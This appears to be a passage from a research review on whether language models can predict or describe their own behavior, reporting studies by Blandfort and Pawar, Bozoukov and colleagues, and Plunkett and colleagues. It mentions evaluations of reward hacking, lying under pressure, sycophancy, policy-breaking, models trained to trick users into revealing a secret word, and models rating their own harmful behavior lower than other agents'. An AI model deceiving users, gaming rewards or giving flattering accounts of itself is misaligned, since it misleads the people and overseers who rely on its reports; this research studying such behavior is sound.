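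These characters are a weak test, though. Being a discus thrower doesn't imply a view on deferring to users, so there was little reason to expect the prompts to change behavior. Characters who differ in the tendency being tested, such as a cautious accountant and a reckless gambler, would be a fairer test.

### Self-description or a description of AI assistants

None of these experiments tests whether a model's answers are about that model in particular. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made this the central question of *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how often 12 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) showed various behaviors under different conditions. In a sycophancy test, for example, each condition was a school or university subject, and the rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer under pushback. They then asked each model to predict its own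 rates and correlated the predictions with the measured rates across conditions. This is also a within-model test, but it varies the situation instead of the model's settings.

Blandfort and Pawar's study covered nine evaluations, including reward hacking, lying under pressure and discrimination. As a control, they asked the same questions about capable AI agents in general. They also checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behavior.

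| Source of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Seeing the test questions helped predict a model's behavior, but asking about that model specifically didn't. The average measured behavior of the other models, which doesn't involve asking anyone, predicted it better than any of these methods (0.53).

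The correlation of 0.04 is low partly because Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in 0 percent of the time in every subject, and the scoring counts constant answers as zero. When the models instead had to choose which of two situations would produce more of the behavior, the correlation rose to 0.22.

A model can also only describe what is distinctive about it if something is. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the distinctive share of the reliable variation as

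1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that noise allows. The share was about 4 percent for knowledge questions, since all the models found the same subjects hard. It reached about 97 percent in tests of whether agents break the policies they are supposed to follow. In the two tests of this kind, questions about the model itself did beat questions about agents in general (0.11 to −0.09, and 0.22 to 0.02). But other models' answers about themselves did about as well (0.24 and 0.21), so the advantage wasn't self-knowledge.

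For harmful behaviors, models given only a description of the situation predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A correlation can't reveal this kind of flattering bias, because subtracting 15 points from every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged.

In another within-model test, Taubenfeld and colleagues checked whether a model more often recommends the actions that fit the statements it agrees with most. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits it was negative.

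### Models trained toward a behavior

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow set of examples, can create a much stronger tendency than a new seed or system prompt would. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices, then asked the models about themselves in new conversations. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) states that the models described their new tendencies with significant accuracy, though nothing in the conversation hinted at those tendencies and the training examples never named them.

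Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reproduced this on open models by training only a small set of added weights in a single layer. They asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The model trained on risky choices described itself correctly in 100 percent of its answers, and a model trained to write insecure code did so in 85 percent. For models trained to trick a user into saying a secret word, the figure was 56 to 66 percent.

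Adding one fixed direction to the model's activations had nearly the same effect as the training. This suggests that the model could answer accurately without drawing on any record of its choices. A constant push toward risk could make it both choose the gamble in a lottery and answer "risk" when asked about its preferences. The push would still be a common cause of both measures, even if they were taken in separate conversations.

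The effect was also specific to each behavior. The directions for risk and for insecure code were nearly perpendicular. When Bozoukov and colleagues applied the risk directions to questions about code, only about 20 percent of the answers described the code as insecure. So success with one trained behavior is no reason to trust a model's answers about another.

Plunkett and colleagues asked models for much finer detail about how they weigh the factors in a choice. They invented preferences for 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, by assigning each character random weights between −100 and +100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. Each character chose the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. The models then made new choices, which the researchers used to estimate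 the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, the models stated how heavily they weighed each attribute.

The stated and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The untrained versions' answers correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have inferred them from the generic knowledge that Blandfort and Pawar found to explain most self-predictions. Training the models on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for characters whose reports weren't in those examples.

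That second round of training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had trained into them, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would buy. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. However, a shared common-sense idea of what such a character would like could guide both the choices and the reports. Testing whether one model's reports predict another model's choices equally well would show how much of the roughly 0.7 correlation is specific to the model.

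Training a model to describe itself can also change the behavior it is describing. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own measured behavior. The models learned to predict the behavior in those records, but the training had changed how they behaved, so their answers partly described their earlier behavior. Anyone who uses this method has to measure the behavior again after the training and compare the answers with the new rates. The improvement in prediction also didn't carry over broadly to other behaviors.
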